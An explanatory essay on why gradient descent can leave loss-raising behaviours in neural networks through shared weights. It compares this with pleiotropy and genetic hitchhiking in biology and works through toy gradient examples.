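# Shared parameters and hitchhiking of costly behaviours in neural networks

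## What it means for a trained network to keep a costly behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers to reduce a chosen measure of error. Trained networks nevertheless keep some behaviours that increase this error. One explanation is that the numbers producing such a behaviour also support a useful capability, which reduces the error more than the behaviour increases it. This resembles pleiotropy in biology, in which one gene affects several traits, and genetic hitchhiking, in which a gene variant spreads because it sits near a favoured variant on the same chromosome. Whether the explanation holds for networks depends a good deal on what it means to "keep" a "costly" behaviour, and both words are ambiguous.

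### Weights, training loss and gradient descent

Most of the adjustable numbers are weights. A neuron is a small unit that takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In the diagrams of *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), an introductory text, every arrow between two neurons has a weight, and every neuron outside the input layer also has a bias, a constant added to its sum. Training adjusts biases in the same way as weights, so "weights" will refer to both. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also contain attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head combines information from other positions (only earlier ones in the models discussed here) and adds the result to the running computation. A small language model may have a hundred or more attention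 heads.

The training loss is the number that training tries to lower. Each training example $i$ has its own loss $\ell_i$, and the training loss is the average over all $N$ examples, where $\theta$ stands for the full list of weights:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$$

*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for language models, where an example is a single token (a word or a piece of one). The loss on a token is high when the model gave that token a low probability of coming next.

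The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, a slope that measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases with the others held still. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) stresses that each step updates all the weights together, with a single learning rate $\eta$ setting the step size. If weight $j$ has slope $g_j$, it moves by $-\eta g_j$. For small steps, the change in loss is approximately the sum of slope times movement over all the weights, so weight $j$ contributes about $-\eta g_j^2$, which is never positive. This is the precise sense in which training pushes every weight towards lower loss.

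In practice, training often moves weights in directions that increase the loss. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much each weight contributed to the change in training loss at each step, for several small image classifiers. Excluding weights with no effect, only 50 to 58 per cent moved in a direction that reduced the loss on an average step. A few whole layers increased the loss on net over the entire run. This happens because training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, carries over momentum from earlier steps, and can overshoot where the loss curves sharply. Such noise could leave behind some changes that increase the loss. But most of the weights alternated between reducing and increasing the loss, so noise is a poor explanation for a costly behaviour that persists over thousands of steps.

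Gradient descent takes smaller steps as the slopes of the training loss flatten. It stops if it exactly reaches a stationary point, a setting of the weights at which every slope is zero. This condition describes only the immediate surroundings of the current weights, so a better setting may exist further away. Because the training loss is an average over examples, its gradient is the average of their gradients, and it can be zero while the gradients for individual examples are large and point in opposing directions.

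Something close to this happens in practice. In language models of 14 million to 472 million weights, Mircea and colleagues found an abrupt slowdown early in training, during which the models increasingly got worse on some tokens as they improved on others. Their cancellation index, which runs from 0 (no cancellation) to 1 (gains and losses exactly offset), rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 over the slowdown. That change alone makes overall progress about ten times slower. Most training runs also stop before reaching a true stationary point. The working rule in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* is to stop once the loss is reasonably small and further updates no longer help much.

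### Removing the behaviour and removing the weights

It therefore seems odd for a trained network to keep a behaviour that raises its loss. The LessWrong essay *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares training to dog breeding. A breeder has to wait for a lucky mutation, whereas gradient descent adjusts each weight over each training example, so it should be much more efficient at removing unwanted patterns. Each step of the argument seems to hold. If a behaviour raises the loss, some weights must produce it. Gradient descent should adjust those weights to weaken the behaviour, and enough updates should remove it.

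The gradient has one entry for each weight, not for each behaviour. A weight that contributes to five behaviours therefore gets a single slope, which adds up its effects on all five.

A costly behaviour is a pattern of outputs that makes the training loss higher than it would be if that pattern alone were absent. We can test for one by taking a table of everything the network outputs on the training examples, changing only the entries that make up the behaviour to what they would have been without it, and recomputing the loss. If the loss falls, the behaviour is costly. This test edits the outputs directly without changing the weights, and there may be no setting of the weights that would produce the edited table.

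The other comparison is between the network's loss before and after removing the weights that produce the behaviour. If those weights also produce a beneficial capability (something the network does that lowers the training loss), removing them also removes that capability, and the loss may well rise.

Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose the training loss is 2.00, the behaviour adds 0.05 to it, and the capability that relies on the same weights takes 0.40 off. Deleting only the behaviour would give 1.95. Deleting the weights would save 0.05 and forfeit 0.40, for a loss of 2.35. A behaviour of the kind at issue here therefore satisfies

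$$L(\text{behaviour absent}) < L(\text{network as trained}) < L(\text{weights removed})$$

and there is no contradiction between the two inequalities. The puzzle only arises if one slides from "the network would be better without this behaviour" to "the network would be better without these weights". Call the weights that affect both the behaviour and the capability shared weights.

Researchers make the weight comparison by ablation, switching off a component such as a neuron or an attention head to see what changes. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, describe a typical procedure for heads. They set the output of the chosen heads to zero at every position in the text, leave every other weight unchanged, and do no further training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares ablation to a genetic knockout experiment, in which biologists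 disable a gene to learn what it does.

The method has known weaknesses, which matter whenever an argument rests on the right-hand inequality. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the rest of the network. If a component's output is normally far from zero, setting it to zero may do damage simply because later components have never received that input. Alternatives include replacing the output with its average over some set of inputs, its value on a different input, or the constant that minimizes the loss. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) starts from the same concern, that only part of the damage after an ablation reflects the component's real importance.

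Ablation can also make a component look less important than it was, because later parts of the network can compensate for its absence. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied this compensation, called self-repair. An ablation score is evidence about what a component contributes, but the size of the effect is less reliable than its sign.

No improvement in ablation would solve a larger problem, which is that ablation removes the shared weights entirely, while gradient descent changes them in small steps. The loss could therefore rise when the weights are removed but fall when they are changed slightly. For example, a weight of 3.0 might give a much lower loss than a weight of zero but a higher loss than 2.9.

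The two comparisons show that the behaviour's persistence isn't paradoxical, but they don't explain why training failed to find weights that give the capability without the behaviour. A network of that size may have no such weights. Another possibility is that they exist, but no sequence of small downhill steps leads to them from where training began. Training may also have been heading towards them and stopped too early. These possibilities have different consequences for anyone hoping to remove the behaviour, and the first two depend on when the opposing pulls on the shared weights balance. Unfinished training can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues proved that, in a simplified attention model, training can converge to the best possible joint result on two tasks and still leave a head whose removal would improve performance on one task but worsen it on the other.

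### Three things called costly

People use "costly" of a network's behaviour in at least three ways, and arguments about persistence go wrong when they mix them.

In the strictest sense, a costly behaviour is one that raises the average training loss. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) contains an unusually clean measurement of this kind. It analyses a small transformer whose output breaks down into 12,769 wave-like components. Removing any one of five key frequencies made the loss much worse, but removing everything except 40 components tied to those frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent. If the same holds on the training examples alone, the removed components were costly in the strict sense, although the effect was tiny (the loss ended at about 0.00000007). The removal changed the network's output and not its weights, so it is close to the table exercise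 above. It does not show whether the removed components came from weights that the network needed for something else.

A looser use covers behaviours that raise the loss on some training examples while the average loss holds steady or falls. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed the Pythia language models through early training on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is Mary. For a while the models preferred John, the repeated name. At the low point, the 160-million-parameter model favoured the right name on only 32 per cent of sentences. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to a set of attention heads that copy the repeated name forward. Replacing those heads' output with an average from sentences without a repeated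 name shifted the model's preference back towards Mary. The falling average loss doesn't prove that these heads were useful elsewhere, and the error went away later in training, so this is a temporary harm on particular examples.

McDougall and colleagues offer a more durable case in GPT-2 Small, an older language model. One of its attention heads lowers the score of any word that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". The head also lowers the score of the right answer when that answer is a repeated word, as in the sentence about Mary and John, but it reduces the model's loss over ordinary web text.

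The line between these two uses depends on how narrowly one describes the behaviour. "Suppressing repeated words" lowers GPT-2 Small's average loss, so it isn't costly by the definition above. "Suppressing the right name in sentences of the Mary-and-John type" is costly, provided such sentences occur in the training data, because removing only that pattern would lower the average loss slightly. There must be some limit on how narrow a description can be, or every wrong guess would count as a costly behaviour. A reasonable limit is that the input alone must identify the cases. "Being wrong when the next word was a surprise" doesn't meet this condition, because nothing in the preceding text distinguishes those cases, so no network could drop the pattern. The Mary-and-John sentences do meet it, because their form shows which name is right.

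The remaining use of "costly" is for behaviours that people don't want but that leave the training loss unchanged or lower it. Hallucination, the confident statement of plausible falsehoods, is the standard example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to match a large body of text, leads to such errors even if the text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but its training loss would be high because it would match the text very poorly. The training objective itself favours this sort of hallucination, so shared weights aren't needed to explain why it persists.

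The discussion below covers only behaviours that raise the training loss, either on average or on some identifiable part of the examples. Which behaviours these are can change when the loss changes. Developers usually train a language model again after pretraining, often partly to reduce hallucination. If the new loss penalises false statements, a behaviour that pretraining favoured becomes costly, and if it survives the new training, the question about shared weights applies to it too.

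## Pleiotropy and genetic hitchhiking in biology

Evolutionary biology has an older version of this puzzle. Organisms keep many traits that lower their fitness (roughly, the number of offspring they leave), even though natural selection should remove them. Pleiotropy and genetic hitchhiking are two standard explanations. People often confuse the two, since in both cases something harmful spreads because it is inherited with something useful.

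In pleiotropy, a single gene has both a useful effect and a harmful one. A parent either passes on that variant of the gene or doesn't, so reshuffling genes cannot give a child the useful effect without the harmful one. Hitchhiking involves two genes that lie close together on a chromosome. Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes when an organism makes eggs or sperm, can separate them. Shared weights in a neural network look much more like pleiotropy, since the same weight contributes to both the behaviour and the capability. Hitchhiking in the strict sense requires a process that copies whole sets of parameters together. Some computer search methods do this, but gradient descent does not.

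### One gene with two effects

Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, set out to explain why animals age when selection should lengthen life. Other things being equal, an animal that deteriorates slowly leaves more offspring than one that deteriorates quickly. August Weismann had proposed in 1891 that selection built a death mechanism into animals to remove worn-out ones, but decades of research had failed to find it. Alex Comfort had argued that ageing is irrelevant to selection because almost no wild animal lives long enough to become senile. Williams replied that the decline starts well before senility. Athletic records and life tables show people deteriorating through their thirties, when survival still affects how many children they have.

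Williams's own answer was that some genes help early in life and harm later. Even if bodies never wore out, accidents and other hazards would leave fewer individuals alive at each successive age. A late harm therefore affects less of an individual's expected reproduction than an early benefit does. Adapting a model by Sewall Wright, Williams wrote the fitness of a gene with $n$ effects, relative to its alternative, as

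$$W = (1 + m_1p_1)(1 + m_2p_2)\cdots(1 + m_np_n)$$

Here $m_i$ is the size of an effect, positive or negative, and $p_i$ is the share of expected lifetime reproduction that the effect can influence. The gene spreads if $W$ is above 1. Suppose a variant causes a 5 per cent benefit before maturity, when $p$ is 1, and a 30 per cent harm at an age when only a tenth of expected reproduction remains. Then $W = 1.05 \times 0.97 = 1.0185$, so the variant spreads even though the harm is six times as large as the benefit.

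Williams imagined a gene that helps young bones calcify but later calcifies the arteries. Real examples were scarce in 1957. His best were two fruit-fly mutations, black and speck, which lengthen the lives of male flies in the laboratory but are rare in nature. He inferred that the normal variants must confer some earlier advantage. Researchers have since found better examples. *Evolution of ageing as a tangle of trade-offs* (Maklakov and Chapman, 2019) cites a swordtail fish in which a cancer-promoting gene raises the risk of melanoma but also gives a size advantage.

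Selection can later reduce the harm a pleiotropic gene causes. Once the bone gene had spread, selection would favour variants of other genes that suppressed calcification in the arteries. The advantage of such variants would shrink as the suppression neared completion, so Williams expected selection to remove most of the harm but probably never all of it.

Changing when a gene acts can also weaken the link between its effects. Maklakov and Chapman describe experiments on *daf-2*, a gene that affects development, reproduction and lifespan in a small worm. Turning the gene down from the egg or early larval stage lengthened the worms' lives but reduced their early reproduction. Turning it down only after sexual maturity gave the same gain in lifespan with no loss of reproduction, so the loss came from reducing *daf-2* activity during development. The claim that "no reshuffling can part them"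 therefore applies only to recombination. A change elsewhere in the genome, or in when the gene acts, may still remove the harmful effect.

### When a trait rises against selection

Williams's equation deals with one gene at a time. Most traits depend on many genes, and in 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande gave an equation for how several such traits change together over one generation:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\beta$$

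The left-hand side is the change in each trait's population average. The selection gradient $\beta$ has one entry per trait, which measures how steeply fitness rises with that trait while the others stay fixed. $G$ is the genetic covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the genetic variances, which measure how much each trait varies in the population for genetic reasons. Its off-diagonal entries are covariances, which measure how far gene variants that raise one trait also tend to raise another.

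Take two traits, each with a variance of 1, and a covariance of 0.8 between them. Selection favours higher values of trait one, with a gradient of +0.5, and lower values of trait two, with a gradient of −0.1. The equation gives

$$\Delta \bar{z}_1 = 1(0.5) + 0.8(-0.1) = +0.42$$

$$\Delta \bar{z}_2 = 0.8(0.5) + 1(-0.1) = +0.30$$

Trait two rises although selection opposes it. Selection on trait two alone would lower it by 0.10, but selection on trait one raises it by 0.40. With these gradients, any covariance above 0.2 makes trait two rise.

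The population still gets fitter overall. Multiplying each trait's change by its gradient and adding the results gives an approximate gain in log fitness of 0.18 (0.21 from trait one, less 0.03 from trait two). Without covariance, the gain would have been 0.26. The covariance therefore slows adaptation as well as causing a harmful change in trait two.

The example covers only one generation, so it doesn't show that the covariance permanently prevents selection from reducing trait two. Suppose that selection against trait two later strengthens until the gradients are +0.5 and −0.5. Trait one then rises by 0.10 and trait two falls by 0.10, a fifth of the speed they would have with no covariance. If the covariance were exactly 1, the two effects would cancel and neither trait would change, even though selection still acted on each. Selection can therefore separate two strongly correlated traits,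 though slowly, unless their genetic correlation is perfect. The same distinction will matter for gradient descent, which has a close counterpart of Lande's equation.

The covariance in $G$ can come from pleiotropic genes, or from separate genes whose variants occur together more often than chance would predict. $G$ alone is not enough to tell which. Both sources have the same effect over one generation, but their effects differ over many generations because recombination breaks down the associations between separate genes. For genes on different chromosomes, it halves the association every generation.

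Williams used this difference to dismiss linkage, the closeness of two genes on a chromosome, as an explanation of ageing. Linkage might keep a good and a bad effect together for a while in one line of descent, but it would do so across a whole population only if recombination between the genes almost never happened. In that case, Williams remarked, linkage would approach pleiotropy.

### Two genes on one chromosome

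According to Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, the term "hitch-hiking" goes back to a 1967 paper by Kojima and Schaffer. Later work builds on a model that Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974) proposed in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*. They were trying to explain why species with very different population sizes carry similar amounts of genetic variation, when chance alone should remove variation much faster from small populations than from large ones. They suggested that the spread of favourable mutations also removes variation, including in large populations.

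In their model, a favourable mutation arises once, on a single chromosome. A neighbouring gene has two variants, $a$ and $A$, which don't affect fitness, and the chromosome with the mutation happens to carry $a$. As descendants of that chromosome take over the population, $a$ goes with them. Without recombination $A$ would disappear entirely. With recombination, some copies of the favourable mutation end up next to $A$, and $A$ survives at a reduced frequency. For a population of size $N$ whose members carry one copy of each chromosome, the fraction of its original frequency that $A$ keeps is approximately

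$$\frac{c}{s}\log N$$

where $s$ is the advantage of the mutation and $c$ is the chance per generation that recombination separates the two genes. The approximation works while the result is small.

The effect is very local. Maynard Smith and Haigh calculated exact values for a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage in a population of a million. If $c$ is 1 in 100,000, $A$ keeps about 1 per cent of its original frequency. At 1 in 10,000 it keeps 13 per cent, and at 5 in 10,000 about half. A larger $s$ widens the affected region, because the mutation spreads faster and leaves less time for recombination.

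The passenger in this model is neutral. Good and Desai (2014), in *Deleterious passengers in adapting populations*, analysed harmful passengers in the absence of recombination. If the favourable mutation increases fitness by $s$ and the passenger reduces it by $d$, a chromosome carrying both has a net advantage of $s - d$. The pair can spread through the whole population if $s$ exceeds $d$, but loses out to chromosomes that carry neither if $d$ is larger.

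This rule sets a ceiling on the cost, and typical passengers fall far below it. When favourable mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time, Good and Desai found that harmful mutations with $d$ below $s$ take over at approximately the following rate, as a fraction of the rate for neutral ones:

$$\frac{1 - (d/s)^2}{1 + d/(2NUs)}$$

Here $U$ is the rate at which favourable mutations arise per genome per generation. Suppose the population is a million, the advantage is 1 per cent and $U$ is one in a billion. A mutation that lowers fitness by half a per cent easily satisfies the rule, but it takes over at only 0.3 per cent of the neutral rate. The reduction in fitness has to fall to about 0.002 per cent before the mutation takes over at half the neutral rate. This is because favourable mutations are so rare that selection usually has time to remove a harmful mutation before a favourable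 one arises on the same chromosome.

Recombination gives selection another way to remove the passenger. Suppose $s$ is 5 per cent and $d$ is 2 per cent, so that the pair spreads with an advantage of 3 per cent. If recombination in one carrier joins the favourable mutation to the ordinary version of the neighbouring gene, the new chromosome has the full 5 per cent advantage. Chance could easily eliminate it in the first few generations, but if it survives them, its descendants will outgrow the original pair. The recombination has to happen before the pair takes over completely, because after that no ordinary version of the neighbouring gene is left in the population. The disadvantage then remains until a new mutation reverses it or makes up for it.

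Chun and Fay (2011), in *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome*, found some evidence for harmful hitchhikers in humans. They examined 48,558 variants that alter a protein and classed 29 per cent as harmful because they change positions that have stayed the same across many other species. Compared with the rest of the genome, the ratio of harmful to neutral variants was 1.09 times higher in regions where at least two tests of selection found signs of recent hitchhiking, and 1.87 times higher in regions where all nine tests did.

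The hitchhiking regions contained about the same number of harmful variants as other regions, though, and fewer neutral ones. Chun and Fay attribute this to the way a spreading chromosome eliminates many common variants, which tend to be neutral, and raises the frequency of some rare ones, which are more often harmful. A possible example is the pigmentation gene *TYR*. One of its variants, associated with an absence of freckles in Europeans, is a likely target of selection. Another variant in the gene, associated with mild ocular albinism and a higher risk of skin cancer, has a frequency of 21 per cent in the European sample.

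The size of this effect is uncertain. Chun and Fay's simulations predicted that the excess of harmful variants would be greatest among common variants, but in the human data it was about the same at every frequency. Their classification method also labelled as harmful five of the six protein-altering variants that selection had probably favoured, so the label partly reflects difference from other species. Only 11.5 per cent of the harmful variants were in hitchhiking regions, and Chun and Fay attribute most of the common harmful variants to other causes, such as past reductions in the size of human populations.

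Evidence from laboratory yeast is similarly mixed. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* (2024) contrasts two earlier experiments. In one, yeast that evolved without sex, and so without recombination between lineages, ended up less fit than yeast that evolved with sex, and the experimenters attributed this to harmful hitchhiking mutations. The other measured the effects of individual hitchhiking mutations and found that only about 3 per cent were significantly harmful. Both results could be right if most hitchhiking mutations are slightly harmful, with effects too small for a growth test to detect individually but substantial when combined.

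### Selection of a trait and selection for it

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober drew a distinction that applies to both mechanisms. He illustrated it with a child's toy, a tube containing balls of several sizes and a series of discs whose holes get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. Shaking the tube sorts the balls, and only the smallest reach the lowest level. All the balls of a given size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. The toy therefore selects green balls, but not because they are green. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* green balls and selection *for* small size. "Selection for" refers to the property that caused the success, and "selection of" refers to everything that came along with it.

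In Williams's example, there is selection for hard bones and selection of hard arteries. When a harmful mutation spreads beside a useful one, there is selection for the useful mutation and selection of the harmful one. In both cases the trait carried along is harmful, whereas being green makes no difference in the toy. The toy would match them better if its green paint were slightly sticky, so that green balls sometimes jammed in the holes but still got through more often than larger balls.

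Sober's distinction removes a common reason for thinking that a persistent trait must be beneficial. The persistence of hard arteries is not evidence that they help, and a trained network's retention of a behaviour is likewise not evidence that the behaviour lowers the loss. But the distinction doesn't settle whether the two properties can be separated. One could repaint the small balls in the toy, much as recombination can replace a passenger allele. If the only material strong enough for such small balls were green all the way through, repainting would not help, and the toy's owner would have to find a new material.

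### How common harmful trade-offs are

Pleiotropy can preserve a harmful trait, but it may not do so often. Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, measured how often single mutations in *E. coli* help in one environment and harm in another. Earlier studies had mostly looked at mutations that strong selection had already favoured. To get a sample less biased by selection, Sane and colleagues grew 38 lines of bacteria and restarted each line every day from an arbitrary colony, which gave selection little chance to act. They identified 80 samples that each differed from their immediate ancestor by one mutation. They measured how fast each grew on 11 carbon sources, such as glucose and lactose, and ignored changes in growth rate of less than 5 per cent.

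Eleven sources make 55 pairs, so 80 mutations give 4,400 comparisons. In about 46 per cent of these, the mutation was pleiotropic, meaning that it affected growth on both sources. The two effects were in the same direction in 35 per cent of comparisons and antagonistic, helping on one source and harming on the other, in only 11 per cent. If the effects on the two sources had been independent, about 16 per cent would have been antagonistic.

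Although a trade-off between any two particular sources was rare, 72 of the 80 mutations were antagonistic for at least one pair of sources, and the median mutation was antagonistic for six of the 55 pairs. Many of these trade-offs were lopsided, with a large benefit on one source and a small harm on the other.

Sane and colleagues also report that antagonism was even rarer among beneficial mutations, at about 4 per cent against roughly 40 per cent expected by chance. This is hard to reconcile with the 11 per cent. Every antagonistic case involves a mutation that is beneficial on one of the two sources, so leaving out non-beneficial mutations should raise the antagonistic share. The 4 per cent may have a different denominator from the chance figure. Two earlier studies cited by Sane and colleagues found antagonism in 10 to 14 per cent of about 20 beneficial mutations, which is probably a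 safer estimate. All these numbers come from bacterial growth, mostly on different foods, and trade-offs between less similar traits could be more common.

A longer experiment shows how easy it is to mistake another process for a trade-off. Since 1988, twelve populations of *E. coli* have been evolving in flasks where glucose is the only carbon source that nearly all of them can use. An early analysis, after 20,000 generations, found that the bacteria had become worse at using many other foods. The losses came early, when fitness on glucose was rising fastest, and appeared in parallel across populations. This suggested antagonistic pleiotropy, in which the same mutations that improved growth on glucose impaired growth on other foods.

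Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found that the original test, which used a dye to track respiration, was misleading. When they repeated it, the bacteria appeared to have got worse even on glucose, where their competitive fitness had risen by about 70 per cent. When they measured growth directly instead, they counted 165 increases in growth rate and 99 decreases across the other foods at 20,000 generations.

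By 50,000 generations the balance had shifted to 119 increases and 167 decreases. But the losses were concentrated in populations with defective DNA repair, whose mutation rates can be about 100 times the normal rate. Populations with normal mutation rates still had more increases than decreases, 80 to 52. If adaptation to glucose had caused the losses, these populations, which had also adapted to glucose, should have suffered them too. Leiby and Marx concluded that most of the losses came from mutations that did no harm on glucose. Because the flasks contained no other food, selection did not preserve the ability to use other foods.

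Ribose and maltose were exceptions. Every population lost the ability to use ribose early on, and growth on maltose also tended to decline. Antagonistic pleiotropy predicts such parallel losses, but the pattern across populations is only indirect evidence for it. Leiby and Marx note that the only sure test is to alter the strains genetically and isolate the effect of each mutation, to see whether the one that helps on glucose also impairs growth on other sugars.

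## When gradient descent keeps a costly behaviour on shared weights

We can calculate how each weight in a neural network affects the loss on each training example. This gives an exact condition for the kind of trade-off that biologists usually infer from growth rates.

Put the examples on which the behaviour raises the loss in group B, and all the others in group A. For the attention head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses repeated words, group B would contain sentences like the one about Mary and John, and group A the ordinary text on which the head helps. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the two groups' contributions to the average, the training loss is

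$$L = L_A + L_B$$

### The persistence condition

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two parts. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction $-(g_A + g_B)$. For small steps, the change in $L_B$ is its slope times the movement, summed over all the weights. This sum is an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$\frac{dL_B}{dt} = -(g_B \cdot g_B) - (g_A \cdot g_B)$$

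Here $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate.

The term $-(g_B \cdot g_B)$ is the pressure against the behaviour, and it is never positive. The other term is a side effect of improving the capability. If $g_A \cdot g_B$ is negative, a small gradient step on $L_A$ alone would raise $L_B$. This is gradient conflict, which *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines equivalently as a negative cosine between two gradients. In general, a step of size $\alpha$ on one task changes the loss on another by about $-\alpha$ times the inner product of their gradients (*Recon*, 2023).

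Conflict alone doesn't make the behaviour worse, because training also acts on group B directly. $L_B$ rises only while

$$-(g_A \cdot g_B) > g_B \cdot g_B$$

Geometrically, the part of $g_A$ that points directly against $g_B$ must be longer than $g_B$. Some researchers use "conflict" only for this stronger case. *PiKE* (2025), for instance, counts a conflict only when a task's gradient opposes the gradient of the whole loss. For $L_B$, this is the same inequality.

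Training settles where $g_A = -g_B$. The pressure against the behaviour remains, but an equal and opposite pressure from the capability cancels it. If $g_B$ is zero at that point, there is no pressure to cancel, and the shared weights are not keeping the behaviour in place.

Gradient descent adjusts a shared weight according to whether a small change would lower the summed loss. The balance is therefore between the slopes of the capability's benefit and the behaviour's penalty at the current weight, rather than between their totals.

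### One weight, then two

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, with

$$L_A = 9(w-1)^2, \qquad L_B = w^2$$

The capability works best at $w = 1$, and the behaviour disappears at $w = 0$, where training starts. At $w = 0.5$, the slopes are $g_A = -9$ and $g_B = 1$. The pressure against the behaviour contributes $-1$ to the rate of change of $L_B$, and the side effect of improving the capability contributes $+9$, so $L_B$ rises at a rate of 8. It keeps rising until $w = 0.9$, where training stops because the slopes, $-1.8$ and $+1.8$, cancel.

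At that point $L_A$ is 0.09 and $L_B$ is 0.81, for a training loss of 0.90. Deleting only the behaviour from the outputs would lower the loss to 0.09, while setting the weight to zero would raise it to 9. Both inequalities given earlier therefore hold.

A chromosome either carries a harmful gene variant or doesn't, but a weight can take a value in between. Here that compromise also makes the capability slightly worse, since $L_A$ would be zero at $w = 1$. Penalising the behaviour more heavily always weakens it in this example, but can increase the loss it adds. If the behaviour's loss is $9w^2$ instead of $w^2$, training ends at $w = 0.5$ and the behaviour adds 2.25 to the loss instead of 0.81. The added loss doesn't fall back to 0.81 until the penalty reaches $81w^2$, which brings the weight down to 0.1.

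Now add a second weight $v$ that affects only the behaviour:

$$L_A = 9(w-1)^2, \qquad L_B = (w-v)^2$$

Both $L_A$ and $L_B$ are zero at $w = v = 1$, and gradient descent from zero reaches that point. $L_B$ rises before it falls, because the steep slope of $L_A$ pushes $w$ up before $v$ has moved much. With a learning rate of 0.01, $L_B$ peaks at about 0.52 on step 12 and doesn't fall below 0.005 until step 147. Anyone who inspected the network on step 12 would find a costly behaviour and a shared weight, and could easily mistake a temporary stage of training for a permanent trade-off.

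### Four reasons why a cost persists

The second weight removes the whole cost because it has a strong effect, carries no penalty and receives a gradient from many examples. A real network may have no such weight, or its weight may lack one or more of these advantages.

If no separating weights exist, no change to the weights can weaken the behaviour without harming the capability, so the harm it does is permanent. This is true of the one-weight network and of the simplified attention model in which Nguyen and colleagues proved that a head can still harm one task at the best joint result. More training can't help in such cases, so the network, the data or the loss has to change. In practice the outcome is much the same if separating weights exist but every path to them first raises the loss, although a large or noisy step might get past that rise.

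Separating weights may also exist but change slowly. Suppose $v$ has a tenth of its previous influence, so that $L_B = (w - 0.1v)^2$. The slope with respect to $v$ is ten times smaller, and each unit of change in $v$ has a tenth of the effect, so the correction is about a hundred times slower. At the same learning rate, $L_B$ takes roughly 14,000 steps to fall below 0.005. The extra loss is temporary, but a training run may well end before it disappears.

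Shared structure should learn first because it receives a gradient from every use it serves. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) analyses simplified networks in which different inputs switch on different pathways. In these networks, more sharing leads to faster learning, so the most widely shared pathways come to dominate the solution. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, extended the analysis to small ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero whenever their input is negative. The networks had to produce the properties of various objects in three contexts. Some properties were the same in all three contexts, and others applied in only one.

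The networks could have solved the task in the obvious way, with one pathway for the common properties and a separate one for each context. After training, they instead behaved as though each context-specific pathway was active in two contexts and contributed to the answers for all three. This caused errors that other pathways learned to cancel, much as $v$ cancels the unwanted effect of $w$. Jarvis and colleagues found that networks tended to share more when there were more contexts or more layers. In a simpler task with two possible solutions, the network followed whichever one lowered the loss faster.

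A third reason is that regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small, can discourage the larger weights that separation needs. If we add a penalty of $v^2$ to the original two-weight network, training ends near $w = 0.947$ and $v = 0.474$, with $L_B$ at 0.22. A larger $v$ would lower $L_B$ further, but the penalty would rise by more than the loss fell. Penalising $w$ in the same way only brings $L_B$ down to about 0.18.

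A penalty as strong as $v^2$ is unusual, but a weak one has the same effect on a weight with little influence. If $L_B = (w - 0.1v)^2$ and the penalty is $0.01v^2$, the network again ends with $L_B$ at 0.22, because cancelling the behaviour completely would take a $v$ of about 10. This loss remains as long as the penalty does, and removing the penalty gives the slow-learning case.

Regularisation also encourages sharing in the first place. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) shows that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer trained on two tasks, keeping the weights as small as possible amounts to minimising

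$$\sum_h \sqrt{m_{h,1}^2 + m_{h,2}^2}$$

where $m_{h,1}$ and $m_{h,2}$ are the sizes of neuron $h$'s contributions to the two tasks. One neuron that contributes 1 to each task costs $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Two neurons that serve one task each cost 2. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) likewise concludes that weight decay, the usual form of this penalty, encourages networks to share neurons between outputs. Separating the two uses later means giving up that saving, which is worthwhile only if the loss falls by more.

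Finally, the costly cases may be too rare to produce much gradient. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a simple model in which each class of example has its own weight. If a class makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the data and the step size is $\alpha$, the share of its initial error that remains after $t$ steps is

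$$(1 - \alpha\pi)^t$$

With a step size of 1, a class that makes up a tenth of the data loses 99 per cent of its error in 44 steps, while a class that makes up one part in 10,000 takes about 46,000 steps. A larger step size would not solve this, because it would make training unstable on the common classes.

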